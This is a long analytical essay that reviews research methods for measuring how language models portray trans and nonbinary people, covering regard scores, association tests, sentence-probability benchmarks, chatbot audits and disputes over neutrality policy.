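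By the same guidelines, many stories of hardship shouldn't count as negative. "XYZ was murdered by a neighbor" has no effect on regard, because the murder is not a characteristic of the victim. Annotators should also treat being laid off differently from being fired, which usually reflects on the person. A story about a trans woman whose landlord evicts her out of prejudice should therefore get a neutral label. A classifier trained on 212 sentences may not have learned such a fine distinction, so some of the gap could come from sympathetic stories about people whom others treat badly. People could check this by labelling a few hundred of the texts for whether something bad happens to the person and, separately, whether the text makes the person look bad.

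Descriptions of hardship are harder to judge when they are accurate. *Queer People are People first* (2023), a study of how a model described gay and lesbian people, calls references to their struggle "justified". But it objects that the description of a lesbian businesswoman emphasised her philanthropy and support for inclusion and neglected her business ability. *Unequal Voices* proposes that stories about queer characters should differ from others only where the difference reflects a documented real-life disparity. For example, if surveys show that queer workers in India face more discrimination, stories about their jobs may mention it more often.

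That is a sensible standard, but it is hard to apply to coming out. Researchers would need to know how often people who come out are rejected, and fiction doesn't have to match the statistics. The survey for Ungless and colleagues' taxonomy found that trans people disagree about how often stories should mention suffering. A prompt about coming out, unlike one about dental braces, also raises the subject of gender itself, so some attention to other people's reactions is reasonable.

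Gentle's fear for a job is a problem only if the model nearly always portrays coming out as a disaster, or if the character has no other traits. The regard scores can't identify either problem, because they don't measure what happens in a text.

### What the narrow intervals leave out

Most of the 95% intervals for the gaps are only about two points wide, but they describe the uncertainty in these texts, not in what would happen with other models or other training. The 450,000 texts per model also share names, gender terms and phrasings, so they carry less information than the same number of independent texts would. Adding more texts doesn't reduce the classifier's errors either.

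Each version of a model also comes from a single training run. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so a second run on the same data might produce a different gap. For the claim that the two steps together generally widen the gap, the effective sample is four base models, and the gap widened in three of them. If widening and narrowing were equally likely, the gap would widen in at least three of four models 31% of the time. The rise for Llama 13B is far too large to be explained by chance in which texts were generated, but nobody can tell from this study how typical it is.

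### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison of training stages on models from 2025 or 2026. Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink (2026) come closest in *QueerGen*, which measures regard on newer models, though these are now outdated too. The researchers had 14 models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, complete 3,100 sentences with one word. Some sentences described a "neighbor" or "cousin" with no identity term. Others added one of 20 queer terms, such as "transgender" or "gay", or one of ten non-queer terms, such as "cisgender".

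Ten of the 14 models showed the least negative regard for subjects without an identity label. Most of the open chatbots showed more negative regard for people with non-queer labels than for people with queer ones. The larger closed models were most negative about queer subjects, while the smaller ones were least negative. Newer models therefore don't all share the pattern that Ovalle and colleagues found. However, the main results pool trans people with gay, bisexual and asexual people, and the models' one-word outputs are too short to contain a tragic story.

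Sosto and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain why the closed models were more balanced, but they couldn't test this because they had only the finished versions. A replication would need a developer to publish a current model at every stage of training, as Contextual AI did with older models.

One of *QueerGen*'s ten templates could support a more direct test of dehumanisation. It says that the person "often behaves like a" and leaves the model to supply the noun. Regard, sentiment and toxicity scores don't separate "child", "robot" and "dog" from other unflattering words, but a researcher could sort the nouns by hand and count how often the model produced an animal or a machine for each identity.

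## Ratings, associations and sentence probabilities

Researchers can also test a model for stereotypes by asking it to rate groups of people, asking it to sort words between two groups, or comparing the probabilities it gives to two versions of a sentence. These tests are quick, give each model a simple score, and don't require waiting for the model to generate an offensive text. But when assessing how a model portrays trans people in fiction, a score is useful only if it predicts what the model generates when a user asks for a story.

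### Warmth, competence and contempt

The psychologist Susan Fiske and her colleagues developed the Stereotype Content Model, which describes stereotypes along two dimensions. Warmth is how friendly and well-intentioned a group seems, and competence is how capable it seems. Most groups are seen as high on one and low on the other. According to *How clinicians make (or avoid) moral judgments of patients*, Americans tend to see rich people as cold and competent, and elderly people as warm and incompetent. Homeless people and drug addicts are among the very few groups seen as low on both.

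Groups in this low-low quarter attract contempt and are more often harassed and neglected. Lasana Harris and Fiske used brain scans to link this quarter to dehumanisation. The medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about other people, responded less to homeless people and drug addicts than to other groups. Harris and Fiske called this dehumanised perception. Vaes and colleagues include the finding in their review, but *Differences in Explicit Stereotype Activation among Social Groups* notes that others have not replicated it. Even if the finding is correct, a weaker response in one brain region doesn't show that anyone believes homeless people aren't human.

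### How people and models rated seven groups

Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, asked 97 people and three models how society sees women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people. Transgender people were not among the groups. The results for nonbinary people are relevant here, but they can't substitute for results on trans men and women. The models, tested in August 2024, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the smallest Llama 2, all long outdated.

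Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well words such as "warm" and "competent" described each group. They also picked the most fitting word from a list and supplied words of their own. The questions were about society's view, so the answers show what participants think others believe.

People, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rated the groups similarly. They rated women highest for warmth and men highest for competence, and tended to rate nonbinary and bisexual people low on both. Gemini differed, mostly rating groups high on one trait and low on the other. Ostrow and Lopez compared the models' rankings with people's using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They describe the match as strong for competence and moderate for warmth. With only seven groups, the correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant, so a moderate match could easily be due to chance.

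A low rank also doesn't amount to contempt. The models' average ratings all fell between 3 and 4, so no group was below the middle of the scale. The models rated only positive words, because they often refused to apply negative ones. The survey had no comparison group such as homeless people, so ranking near the bottom of these seven groups doesn't put nonbinary people in the low-low quarter.

The words people most often supplied for nonbinary people were "confused", "weird", "brave", "lost" and "weak", while GPT-3.5 most often supplied "inclusive", "diverse", "empathetic", "courageous" and "progressive". Preference training may have made the model's direct answers more flattering than its stories, so it makes sense to check the stories too.

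Ostrow and Lopez examined generated text using five prompts, such as a request for a story about a nonbinary character, and report 50 outputs per group. They then matched the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the outputs to warmth and competence, partly with word vectors. The groups' order on competence roughly followed the survey, but the overall match with the survey was weaker than in the other tasks.

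The quoted passages about nonbinary characters are sad rather than contemptuous. One character "often felt misunderstood", and "whispers and sideways glances" followed them. Ostrow and Lopez write that all three models frequently generated words about struggle for nonbinary characters. But they give no counts, and only "challenges" is a clear example among the 15 words they list as most distinctive of those texts. The others include "friends", "empathy" and "grace".

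The low ratings therefore accompanied sympathetic stories of hardship, which is a different problem from contempt. Ratings of warmth and competence would also miss some open dehumanisation, since the half-machine scientist in GPT-3.5's story would score well on competence.

### Sorting words between "transgender" and "cisgender"

In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words as fast as they can, and psychologists treat faster responses to a pairing as a sign of a stronger association. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the test into a prompt that gives a model a list of words and asks it to attach one of two group names to each. The score depends on these choices, not on speed.

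Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, adapted the task to the words "transgender" and "cisgender". They drew up eight categories of words, such as morality, appearance and crime, from a list of prejudices that they had compiled in consultation with trans people. Each run used five positive and five negative words from one category, and they did 50 runs per category. The score is

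bias = Nₜ / (Nₜ + Pₜ) + P꜀ / (N꜀ + P꜀) − 1

where N and P are the numbers of negative and positive words, and t and c stand for "transgender" and "cisgender". If a model attaches "transgender" to four negative words and one positive word, and "cisgender" to the rest, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. A score of 1 means that every negative word went to "transgender" and every positive one to "cisgender", and 0 means no bias.

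The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, a smaller version of each, and Llama 3 70B, in English and Spanish. Most scores were positive, with consistent bias on appearance, risk and veracity. The paper shows the size of the scores only in charts, so they are hard to compare with those from other studies. When the researchers asked directly whether it was appropriate to assign good traits to cisgender people and bad ones to transgender people, the models answered no.

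The veracity result is the most worrying, because that word list includes "fake", "counterfeit" and "deceitful" and so tests the old accusation that trans people are deceivers. The risk result is harder to interpret, because its negative words include "assault", "harassment" and "suicide", which a model could associate with trans people as victims. The score does not distinguish being at risk from being a threat. None of the eight categories contrasts people with animals or machines, though researchers could easily add one that does.

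Hirsch and colleagues also had the models schedule medical appointments. They invented 100 patients, described only by name, age, sex at birth and gender identity, and drew 100 pairs from them, each with one trans and one cis patient. They asked the models which patient should go first for eight kinds of appointment, and presented each pair in both orders. The OpenAI and Gemini models chose the trans patient significantly more often for HIV, other sexually transmitted infections and mental health. Most models favoured the cis patient for gynaecology, breast care and prostate studies.

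Asking for an explanation often reduced the bias in gynaecology and prostate appointments, but not in the HIV, infection and mental health ones. Giving both patients equally urgent symptoms reduced the differences without removing them. In one explanation, GPT-4o preferred a cis woman to a trans man because she matched a gynaecology clinic's "typical patient demographic", which replaces medical need with a stereotype about who has it. However, the paper's description of the pairs doesn't mention matching the patients by sex at birth. If some pairs set a cis woman against a trans woman, choosing the cis woman for a transvaginal ultrasound could be reasonable.

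A general negative association with "transgender" in one task doesn't fully explain the decisions in the other, where trans patients went first for some services. These decisions seem to depend on specific beliefs about what trans people need, which a single score for positive and negative words can't capture.

The score can also depend on whether the model reasons, which means generating intermediate steps before its answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the association task with and without reasoning on 15 other stereotypes, none about trans people. Reasoning cut the average score from 0.589 to 0.181 for Claude Opus 4.1. The score was 0.413 for GPT-4.1 and 0.130 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, though these are two different models. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 barely changed. Many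 newer chatbots reason by default, so scores from older models without reasoning may be a poor guide to theirs.

### Comparing the probabilities of two sentences

*WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the sentence pairs that Ovalle and colleagues later used. Its stereotypes come from the answers of 295 people, and combining them with templates, names and identity terms produced 45,540 pairs. One pair consists of "No one likes transgender people because they are faking their identity" and the same claim about cisgender people.

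The score uses only the words that the two sentences share:

score(S) = log P(u₁ | context) + log P(u₂ | context) + …

Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the shared words. The context is the rest of the sentence for models like BERT, which fill in gaps, and everything before the word for models that generate text from left to right. Leaving out the identity word keeps a rare term such as "nonbinary" from lowering the score. The final bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence has the higher score, so 50 means no overall preference.

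Felkner and colleagues tested 20 models, and the results for nonbinary and transgender people varied enormously:

| Model | Nonbinary | Transgender |
|---|---|---|
| BERT large, uncased | 33.55 | 73.42 |
| BERT large, cased | 75.92 | 70.23 |
| GPT-2 | 87.53 | 56.43 |
| GPT-2 medium | 58.49 | 27.21 |
| GPT-2 XL | 53.70 | 43.50 |
| BART-base | 92.44 | 95.11 |

The nonbinary scores in the full study ranged from 33.55 to 92.44. The two large BERT models differ mainly in whether they distinguish capital letters, yet one appears biased against nonbinary people and the other in their favour. All the models are small and old. The largest had 7.1 billion parameters, while many models in use even in 2023 had hundreds of billions.

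Part of the problem is that each pair counts fully towards one side, whether the shared words are 1% more probable after "nonbinary" than after "cisgender" or a thousand times more probable. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) reanalyses CrowS-Pairs, the older benchmark on which Felkner and colleagues modelled theirs. The models preferred the stereotyped sentences, but the average differences in score were not significant. There are also only 1,732 nonbinary pairs, and many differ only in a name or template, so they are far from independent.

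The score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, and it averaged 66.50 over all identities and models. Felkner and colleagues interpret this as models associating the stereotypes with queer people about twice as often as with straight people. That goes too far, because a model could give the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in every pair and still almost never generate any of those sentences.

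Morch and Braun extended the test to German in *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (August 2026). They translated the original pairs and added 387 new ones based on a survey of 103 German-speaking queer people. The eight models they tested were again small and old. Nonbinary scores ranged from 51.4 to 89.2 on the translated pairs and from 10.4 to 84.4 on the new ones. Multilingual BERT scored 78.0 on the translated pairs and 10.4 on the new ones, so the choice of sentences reversed its result.

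Morch and Braun's results don't support their conclusion that bias against trans people was consistently the highest. On the new pairs, the average score was 63.5 for trans people, 66.6 for queer people and 35.7 for nonbinary people, the lowest of any group. Their methods section also describes masking the words that differ between the sentences in a pair, whereas WinoQueer masks the words the sentences share. If the code did this, the scores partly measure how probable each identity word is.

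They also introduced a "soft score" to show how strong a preference is:

soft score = 100 × s₂ / (s₁ + s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the log-probability scores of the stereotyped and comparison sentences. Multilingual BERT's 10.4 becomes a soft score of 42.8, which looks much closer to balanced. But a ratio of logarithms can make a big difference look small. If s₁ is −40 and s₂ is −30, the soft score is 42.9, even though the shared words are about 22,000 times less probable in the stereotyped sentence. Reporting the average difference, s₁ − s₂, would be clearer.

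### Do the scores predict stories?

Of these studies, only Ostrow and Lopez's compares ratings and stories directly, because it collected both from the same models. The two roughly matched on competence, which is some evidence that ratings predict stories. But the comparison covers only seven groups and three models, and the ratings did little to predict the stories of hardship.

The best supporting evidence for word associations concerns decisions. Bai and colleagues found that a one-point rise in GPT-4's association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If the odds were even at a score of 0, the model would discriminate 73% of the time at a score of 1. But they put both tasks in the same prompt, so the first answer could have influenced the second, and they describe the predictive value of implicit bias as debated. They also found that GPT-4 generated texts about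 different groups with similar sentiment, despite its strong associations. Sentiment tools miss a lot, but this result gives little reason to think that associations carry over into open-ended writing.

Sentence probabilities seem closest to story-writing, since a model generates stories from probabilities, but a user's request creates a very different context from a sentence that already contains most of an insult. In Ovalle and colleagues' study, the rewards for stigmatising sentences matched the gap in regard for only one of four models. WinoQueer's lead author has since found that the scores don't reliably predict results on another short test. In *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, Felkner, Lim and May (2025) asked models whether, for example, "Riley is nonbinary" implies "Riley is just confused", and the probability scores explained at most a third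 of the variation in the results. Further training on news about LGBTQ+ people improved one BERT model's probability score from 70.69 to 58.52, but worsened its score on the new test from 63.22 to 79.50.

Studies of other stereotypes give stronger evidence against relying on short tests. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared three short tests of gender and occupation, based on word probabilities, with longer tasks in which models wrote bedtime stories, user profiles and language exercises. The middle-sized Llama 2 was the least biased of its family on all three short tests. On the longer tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected from choosing a model at random. Results also differed between the longer tasks, so even a good test of bedtime stories may not predict bias in another kind of text.

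Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, turned multiple-choice questions about stereotypes into story openings and had ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, continue them. In English, models' bias on the questions had no detectable relationship to their bias in the stories (p = 0.832), and in Korean the relationship was slightly negative (p = 0.048).

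Neither study looked specifically at trans characters, and most of the models are now outdated. Still, this evidence doesn't justify using a rating, an association score or a sentence probability in place of reading stories. The tests are more useful for deciding what to look for. The veracity result, for instance, is a good reason to check whether trans characters in stories are more often liars or impostors.

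Researchers could test the link directly by giving 20 current models all three tests and comparing the scores with matched stories about "a trans woman" and "a woman". With 20 models, a correlation of about 0.44 would be statistically significant. The sentence test would probably work only on open models, because companies rarely give outsiders the probabilities it requires.

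## Answers to questions about trans people, and the dispute over neutrality

People also ask chatbots direct questions about trans people, such as why some people are trans or whether trans women are a danger in public toilets. A model can demean trans people in its answer without inventing a character. People disagree about some of the facts and much of the policy, so they also disagree about what a good answer would be. Researchers who conducted two audits of such answers object to models that present all sides of an issue. But the US government requires the models it buys to be neutral, and lists "transgenderism" among the ideas that it says distort them.

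### Quora questions put to two models

Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and six colleagues took the questions for *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter* from the question-and-answer site Quora. According to Northeastern University's *When asking LLMs questions on trans issues, the answers may surprise you* (2026), the team put 825 questions to ChatGPT and Llama in late 2023, so the versions they tested are long outdated. Michael Ann DeVito, one of the researchers, explained that they used real questions because their own would have reflected how academics write.

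Most of the questions expressed anti-trans sentiment. The answers were mostly supportive, but about 12% were openly transphobic. If each question went once to each model, that is about 200 answers out of 1,650. One of these answers described its author as a 60-year-old Black woman and seemed unrelated to the question. The models did well on simple questions, such as how to use "they" as someone's pronoun, but had difficulty describing medical matters accurately.

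The researchers used reflexive analysis, in which people interpret texts through their own experience instead of independently applying fixed labels. This method suits subtle hostility, but it makes the 12% figure hard to compare with rates from other studies, because another team might classify the same texts differently.

Cisgender members of the team, whom DeVito considers very good allies, sometimes missed hostility that trans members noticed, and the trans members didn't always agree with each other. The trans readers were probably right in many cases, since people who have often heard a coded phrase used against them know what usually accompanies it. "Trans-identified", for example, a term that Eddie Ungless found in image captions, looks harmless to most outsiders. But a more sensitive reader can also see hostility that isn't there. To tell the difference, researchers could ask each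 reader to mark the words that bothered them, then check whether those words are more common in openly hostile writing than in other writing about trans people.

### The case against presenting all sides

Scheuerman and colleagues recommend moving away from "value-neutral" approaches, which they say validate transphobia by presenting "all sides". In the Northeastern University article, DeVito gives the example of gender-affirming care, the treatments that bring a person's body closer to their gender. A model's answer might include the evidence that this care works, followed by a statement that the user has a right to disagree. DeVito argues that this makes a settled scientific question look open, and that the people who ask such questions are often undecided and could be swayed.

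This argument is strong when the evidence clearly supports one answer. If a user asks whether poor parenting makes children trans, giving equal space to both views would misinform them. The argument is weaker when the evidence is thin or the disagreement is about values. DeVito says the data on gender-affirming procedures are all very clear. Studies of adults report high satisfaction with surgery, but systematic reviews have rated the evidence on puberty blockers for adolescents as low in certainty. Data alone cannot settle who should compete in women's sport, because people also disagree about how to weigh fairness against inclusion.

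To test whether answers that present all sides influence undecided people, researchers could give some people an answer of that kind and others an answer that takes a position, and measure their opinions before and after. They can't settle the question by reading the answers alone.

Many trans people want models to present both sides but endorse one, which was the most common preference in the US survey behind the trans and nonbinary harm taxonomy. A model that refuses to take a position or leaves out the opposing view would fail this standard.

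The user's wording also matters. PinkNews' *We asked seven AI tools to list 'pros and cons' of transphobia* (2025) describes an informal test that used a question requiring two sides. The test is useful for checking whether a model will reject a bad premise, but it's a poor guide to how the model answers someone who wants to understand their trans nephew.

### Legal and medical terms in 94% of answers

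The second audit, in 2026, used more recent models. The British news outlet QueerAF and the trans researcher Chloe Turner put 168 questions to each of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The questions covered history, safety, policy, healthcare, personal experience and politics, and drew on a survey of QueerAF's readers. Parsons (2026), in *Revealed*, reports that 94% of the 504 answers used at least one legal or medical term, and concludes that the models present trans existence as a legal or medical issue.

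The sample is large enough to put the rate at roughly 92% to 96% for questions like these. The problem is what the rate measures. One term is enough for an answer to count, so a long answer is likely to qualify whatever its main subject. If each sentence has a probability p of containing such a term, independently of the others, then for an answer of n sentences

P(at least one term) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

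If one sentence in ten contains a legal or medical term, a 27-sentence answer has a 94% chance of being counted, and a 10-sentence answer has a 65% chance. A chatbot could improve its score just by giving shorter answers. The share of each answer that deals with law or medicine would be a better measure.

Many of the questions also invited legal or medical terms. An answer about NHS waiting lists, for example, has to mention healthcare. If half of the questions were about law or health, and every answer to them contained a legal or medical term, the rate for the other half would be 88%. If three quarters were about law or health, the rate for the remaining quarter would be 76%. Those rates would still be high, but they are the relevant ones for the claim that the models bring in law and medicine when the question is about something else.

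Parsons mentions no comparison group. A counterfactual comparison would involve asking a model why some people are trans, why some are gay and why some are left-handed. The answer about left-handedness would probably mention genes and brain development, and few left-handed people would feel it treated them as a medical problem. If answers about trans people used far more clinical language than the others, that would be much better evidence of bias.

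In the audit's best-known quotation, Gemini was asked why some people are transgender and answered that there is no definitive explanation, but that the cause is "a combination of biological, psychological, and social factors". QueerAF's *Understand the LGBTQIA+ news* (2026) objects that the models present trans people as such a combination and "not people". But Gemini was answering a question about causes. ChatGPT gave a similar answer and added that being trans is generally understood not to be a choice or the result of poor parenting, which contradicts two hostile beliefs.

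Turner's own criticism is more persuasive than the 94% figure. Turner argues that the models present trans life as a matter for doctors and courts to decide, and neglect what trans people know about it themselves. Counting terms can't test this claim, because it concerns whose authority the models rely on.

An example in QueerAF's *In the 'room of one' that AI chats create* (2026) supports it better. Maureen, one of four users Turner invented, has a child who has just come out as trans. The school has told the child to use either the toilets for their sex recorded at birth or a separate one, and Maureen asks whether this is normal. Gemini answered that it is "completely normal", and that she should make sure the separate toilet is practical rather than object to the rule. The answer contains no insult and might accurately describe what schools do. But Maureen had asked only whether the rule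 was normal, and the model advised her to accept it. Researchers could test for this pattern by recording whose views each answer cites and whether it encourages the user to defer to an institution.

The same article reports that four in five answers were fully accurate on QueerAF's measure and that two-thirds contained nothing acutely harmful. QueerAF had expected largely transphobic answers, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how well the models did. But the figures imply that about 170 answers contained something the team considered acutely harmful. That sounds far more serious than a mention of the NHS, and it deserves a breakdown of what the harm was and how often each model produced it.

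### When each side wants balance

QueerAF gives another example of why it dislikes presenting both sides. Asked how much risk trans women pose to cis women in public toilets, Claude said the physical risk was "statistically negligible". It then described access to toilets as highly contested, and set out arguments from Sex Matters and For Women Scotland, which campaign for single-sex spaces, alongside the views of two trans rights organisations.

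The model answered the factual question clearly and then described the political dispute, which is close to what most respondents in the US survey wanted. QueerAF has a point that the user asked only about risk, and that repeating an argument just after rejecting its factual basis can give it undeserved weight. But some arguments for single-sex toilets concern privacy, not physical danger, so a low risk of assault doesn't refute them. The fairest test would be to ask about the risk from another group that people often accuse of being dangerous, such as immigrants, and see whether the model also adds the case for excluding them without being asked.

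By contrast, QueerAF wants the model to include the other side when it relies on the Cass Review, a 2024 report on gender services for children in England. About a fifth of the answers with legal or medical terms relied on the review, and only a handful mentioned that it is disputed. QueerAF goes too far in calling the review "widely discredited", because NHS England accepted its recommendations. But some researchers and many trans organisations reject the review's methods or conclusions, so QueerAF is right that an answer relying on it should mention the dispute.

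Conversion therapy, which tries to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity, is a clearer case. QueerAF's *AI was set up to fail LGBTQIA+ people* (2026) criticises models for calling it a pseudoscience but also explaining why people receive it and whom to contact. A historian or a worried friend might need to know why people receive it, but giving out contact details helps the user obtain something the model has just called a pseudoscience.

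### Who decides what counts as neutral

Supporters of trans-led standards argue that every model has somebody's values built into it. In the same article, the anthropologist Mary L. Gray asks who gets to define the categories, the goals and the "acceptable mistakes". A developer who trains a model to avoid controversy has to decide what is controversial. If the model presents a trans person's claim to be who they are as one opinion among several, that person has to defend something other users can take for granted, and many find that demeaning even when the answer is polite.

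In *Build for Everyone* (2026), the LGBTQ media organisation GLAAD tells developers that "neutrality is no longer an option", and criticises training data that presents LGBTQ lives as "fringe" or equal rights as "controversial". It recommends more representative data, consultation with LGBTQ experts, and moderation that removes hate without removing what LGBTQ people write about themselves. Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026) reports that GLAAD hopes to influence companies before bad practices become established, since many apps are built on a few companies' models.

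Critics see the same standards as one side's politics. Gender-critical writers hold that sex is a biological fact that nobody can change, and that it sometimes matters more than gender identity, for example in sport, prisons and medicine. In *Material Girls* (2021), the philosopher Kathleen Stock compares calling trans women "women" to immersing oneself in a fiction. People may choose to do so, she argues, but institutions shouldn't require it. On this view, a benchmark that marks "he" as an error when it refers to a trans woman assumes the answer to the disputed question, and models trained to avoid such errors will present one position on sex and gender as fact and treat the other as abuse.

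These positions conflict over what follows from being trans, such as which words describe a trans woman and which spaces she may use. They conflict less over whether trans people exist than some of the rhetoric suggests. Stock accepts that they do and that the law should protect them from violence and discrimination. The charge that a model is "debating trans people's existence" is therefore fair if the model presents the case for and against treating trans people decently, but less fair if it explains two views of women's prisons.

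Trans critics could reply that this distinction is too neat, because a trans woman who can't use any public toilet safely can't take part in ordinary life, whatever anyone believes about her existence. That is a good reason for a model to explain how a policy would affect her, but not a reason to leave out the arguments for it.

### The US order on "woke AI"

The US government has written one version of the critics' case into its purchasing rules. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI"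 (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The first principle is hard to object to, and trans researchers could use it themselves. An answer would break it by blaming parents for making their children trans, or by presenting the evidence on toilets as evenly balanced if the research shows a negligible risk.

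The second principle is harder to apply because the order isn't neutral about what counts as ideology. Its opening section lists the "incorporation of concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias" as part of DEI. The order doesn't define "transgenderism", which could refer to a theory that gender identity matters more than sex, or to the practice of calling a trans woman "she". A developer who wanted to comply would have to guess which of these the government considers dogma.

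One of the order's examples is an AI model that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The answer was absurd, and hardly any trans person would agree with it. The model's mistake was to treat a rule of courtesy as absolute, which is no reason to abandon the rule in the vast majority of conversations, where nothing else is at stake.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, repeated both principles in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), but made the neutrality principle less pointed by leaving out the words "such as DEI". According to a guidance letter from the Department of Energy (2026), agencies must include the principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models. If a developer breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a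 reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the developer for removing the model.

The order covers only what the government buys, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. It also lets developers meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing material such as the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. A developer could therefore sell one version to agencies and another to the public. But maintaining two versions costs money, so some developers may prefer to make all their models more cautious about trans topics. Researchers could test for this by asking the public and government versions the same questions.

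### Attacks on two sets of standards

GLAAD's guidelines drew criticism as soon as they appeared. In June 2026, the reporter Benedict Segrest (2026) accused GLAAD of wanting companies to censor speech that it considers homophobic while protecting gay expression, in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gay Group Has A Problem With Your AI*. GLAAD would describe the same policy as removing harassment without silencing the people it targets. The two sides disagree about whether a post saying that trans women are men is harassment, so neither description settles how a moderator should handle one.

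Segrest's factual criticisms are stronger than the headline. One of the most shocking quotations in GLAAD's report has the companion chatbot Replika calling for the killing of gay people, "transgenders" and other minorities. Segrest points out that the underlying study took its data from anonymous Reddit posts that omit the user's prompts, so nobody can tell what led to the reply. He also notes that the report's evidence of hostile text about gay people comes partly from GPT-2, a model released in 2019.

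GLAAD admits that these findings come from older models, but says that without more openness from companies it is "effectively impossible" to tell independently whether the problems persist. This is wrong about the models' output, because outsiders can run the same prompts on newer models. Le Jeune and colleagues tested 23 models without access to their training data. GLAAD is right that outsiders usually can't find out why the output changed.

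The article also quotes GLAAD's warning that a model which rigidly associates "woman" with "uterus" or "estrogen" could give harmful advice to a trans woman. It leaves out GLAAD's next point, that the same model could be wrong about cisgender women who have gone through menopause or had a hysterectomy. The full passage makes a practical point that a gender-critical doctor could accept. Medical advice from a model should be based on which organs and hormones a patient has, and neither "woman" nor "female" reliably indicates this.

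Complaints from the other direction also mix up sex and gender. Sibarium (2026), in *A Media Watchdog Released An AI 'Fact-Checker'*, criticises a chatbot from the media ratings firm NewsGuard for suggesting that there are between 72 and "infinite" genders and denying that biological sex is binary. These are separate claims. The first depends on whether "gender" refers to social categories, personal identities or the two sexes, so any number needs a definition. The second depends partly on how one classifies people whose bodies have both male and female characteristics. A fact-checker that answers the first with only a number, or the second with only a yes or no, leaves out the part that would help the user. Sibarium also found basic errors about names and dates, so some of the chatbot's faults may come from poor quality rather than ideology.

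### Meta's rules on mental illness and "it"

The most direct dispute over dehumanisation is about what people may write on social media. In January 2025, Meta rewrote its rules on hateful conduct for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The rules generally forbid insulting people by alleging that their group is mentally ill, but Meta now allows such allegations when they are based on gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate. It also deleted a line banning users from calling transgender or nonbinary people "it". Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress.

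Kaplan's argument has some force for claims about policy. Voters need to be able to discuss whether trans women should compete in women's sport, and a moderator who removes one side of that discussion distorts it. The argument works less well for the exception on mental illness. If political debate justifies calling trans people mentally ill, it is unclear why it doesn't justify saying the same of Muslims or Christians, whose beliefs are also fiercely debated. A neutral rule would allow such insults for every group or for none. This objection doesn't depend on any particular theory of gender.

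A user's claim that all trans people are mentally ill is also mostly wrong as medicine. The World Health Organization no longer classifies being trans as a mental disorder. American psychiatrists do diagnose gender dysphoria, but the diagnosis refers to distress that some trans people feel, not to being trans. The claim therefore contradicts the main medical authorities, though some critics think those authorities changed their position for political reasons.

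Calling trans people mentally ill is dehumanising when it implies that they can't reason, so that nobody needs to listen to what they say about themselves. In Haslam's terms, this denies them higher thought. The label isn't always dehumanising, because people with mental illnesses are as human as anyone else, and treating it as an insult demeans them too. Calling people "it" against their wishes is a simpler case, because it treats them as things.

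Meta's rules apply to users' posts, not to what its models generate, but they could affect the models indirectly if Meta trains them on public posts that its moderators would once have removed. Nobody seems to have measured whether this has happened.

### What both sides could call dehumanising

Much of the dispute doesn't affect the clearest cases of dehumanising language. Someone can believe that sex never changes and still object to a story that portrays trans people as vermin. Meta kept its ban on comparing people to animals and diseases even as it loosened other rules. The US order doesn't require models to degrade anyone. Similarly, a British appeal tribunal ruled in Maya Forstater's case in 2021 that equality law protects the belief that sex can't change, but warned that people who hold it can't misgender trans people with impunity.

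| How the text portrays trans people | Could both sides call it dehumanising? | What they would still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| As vermin, a disease or monsters | Yes | Very little, if the text endorses the comparison |
| As objects or machines, or as "it" against their wishes | Probably | Whether "it" needs a rule of its own |
| As people without reason, remorse or affection | Probably | How often this must happen before it counts as a pattern |
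| As mentally ill because they are trans | Only in some cases | Whether this is a medical opinion or an insult |
| With pronouns that match their sex recorded at birth | No | Whether this states a fact or denies who they are |
| Mainly through law or medicine | No | Whether the user's question called for it |

The second column is a judgement about what each side's arguments allow, and researchers could test it. They could give trans and gender-critical annotators the same 400 answers and stories and ask which portray someone as less than human. Suppose majorities of both groups mark 12 texts, and a majority of only the trans group marks another 40. The rate would be 3% if both groups must agree and 13% if a majority of trans annotators is enough. Publishing both rates would be more informative than averaging them, because the first doesn't depend on anyone's view of pronouns and the other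 40 texts show what the groups disagree about.

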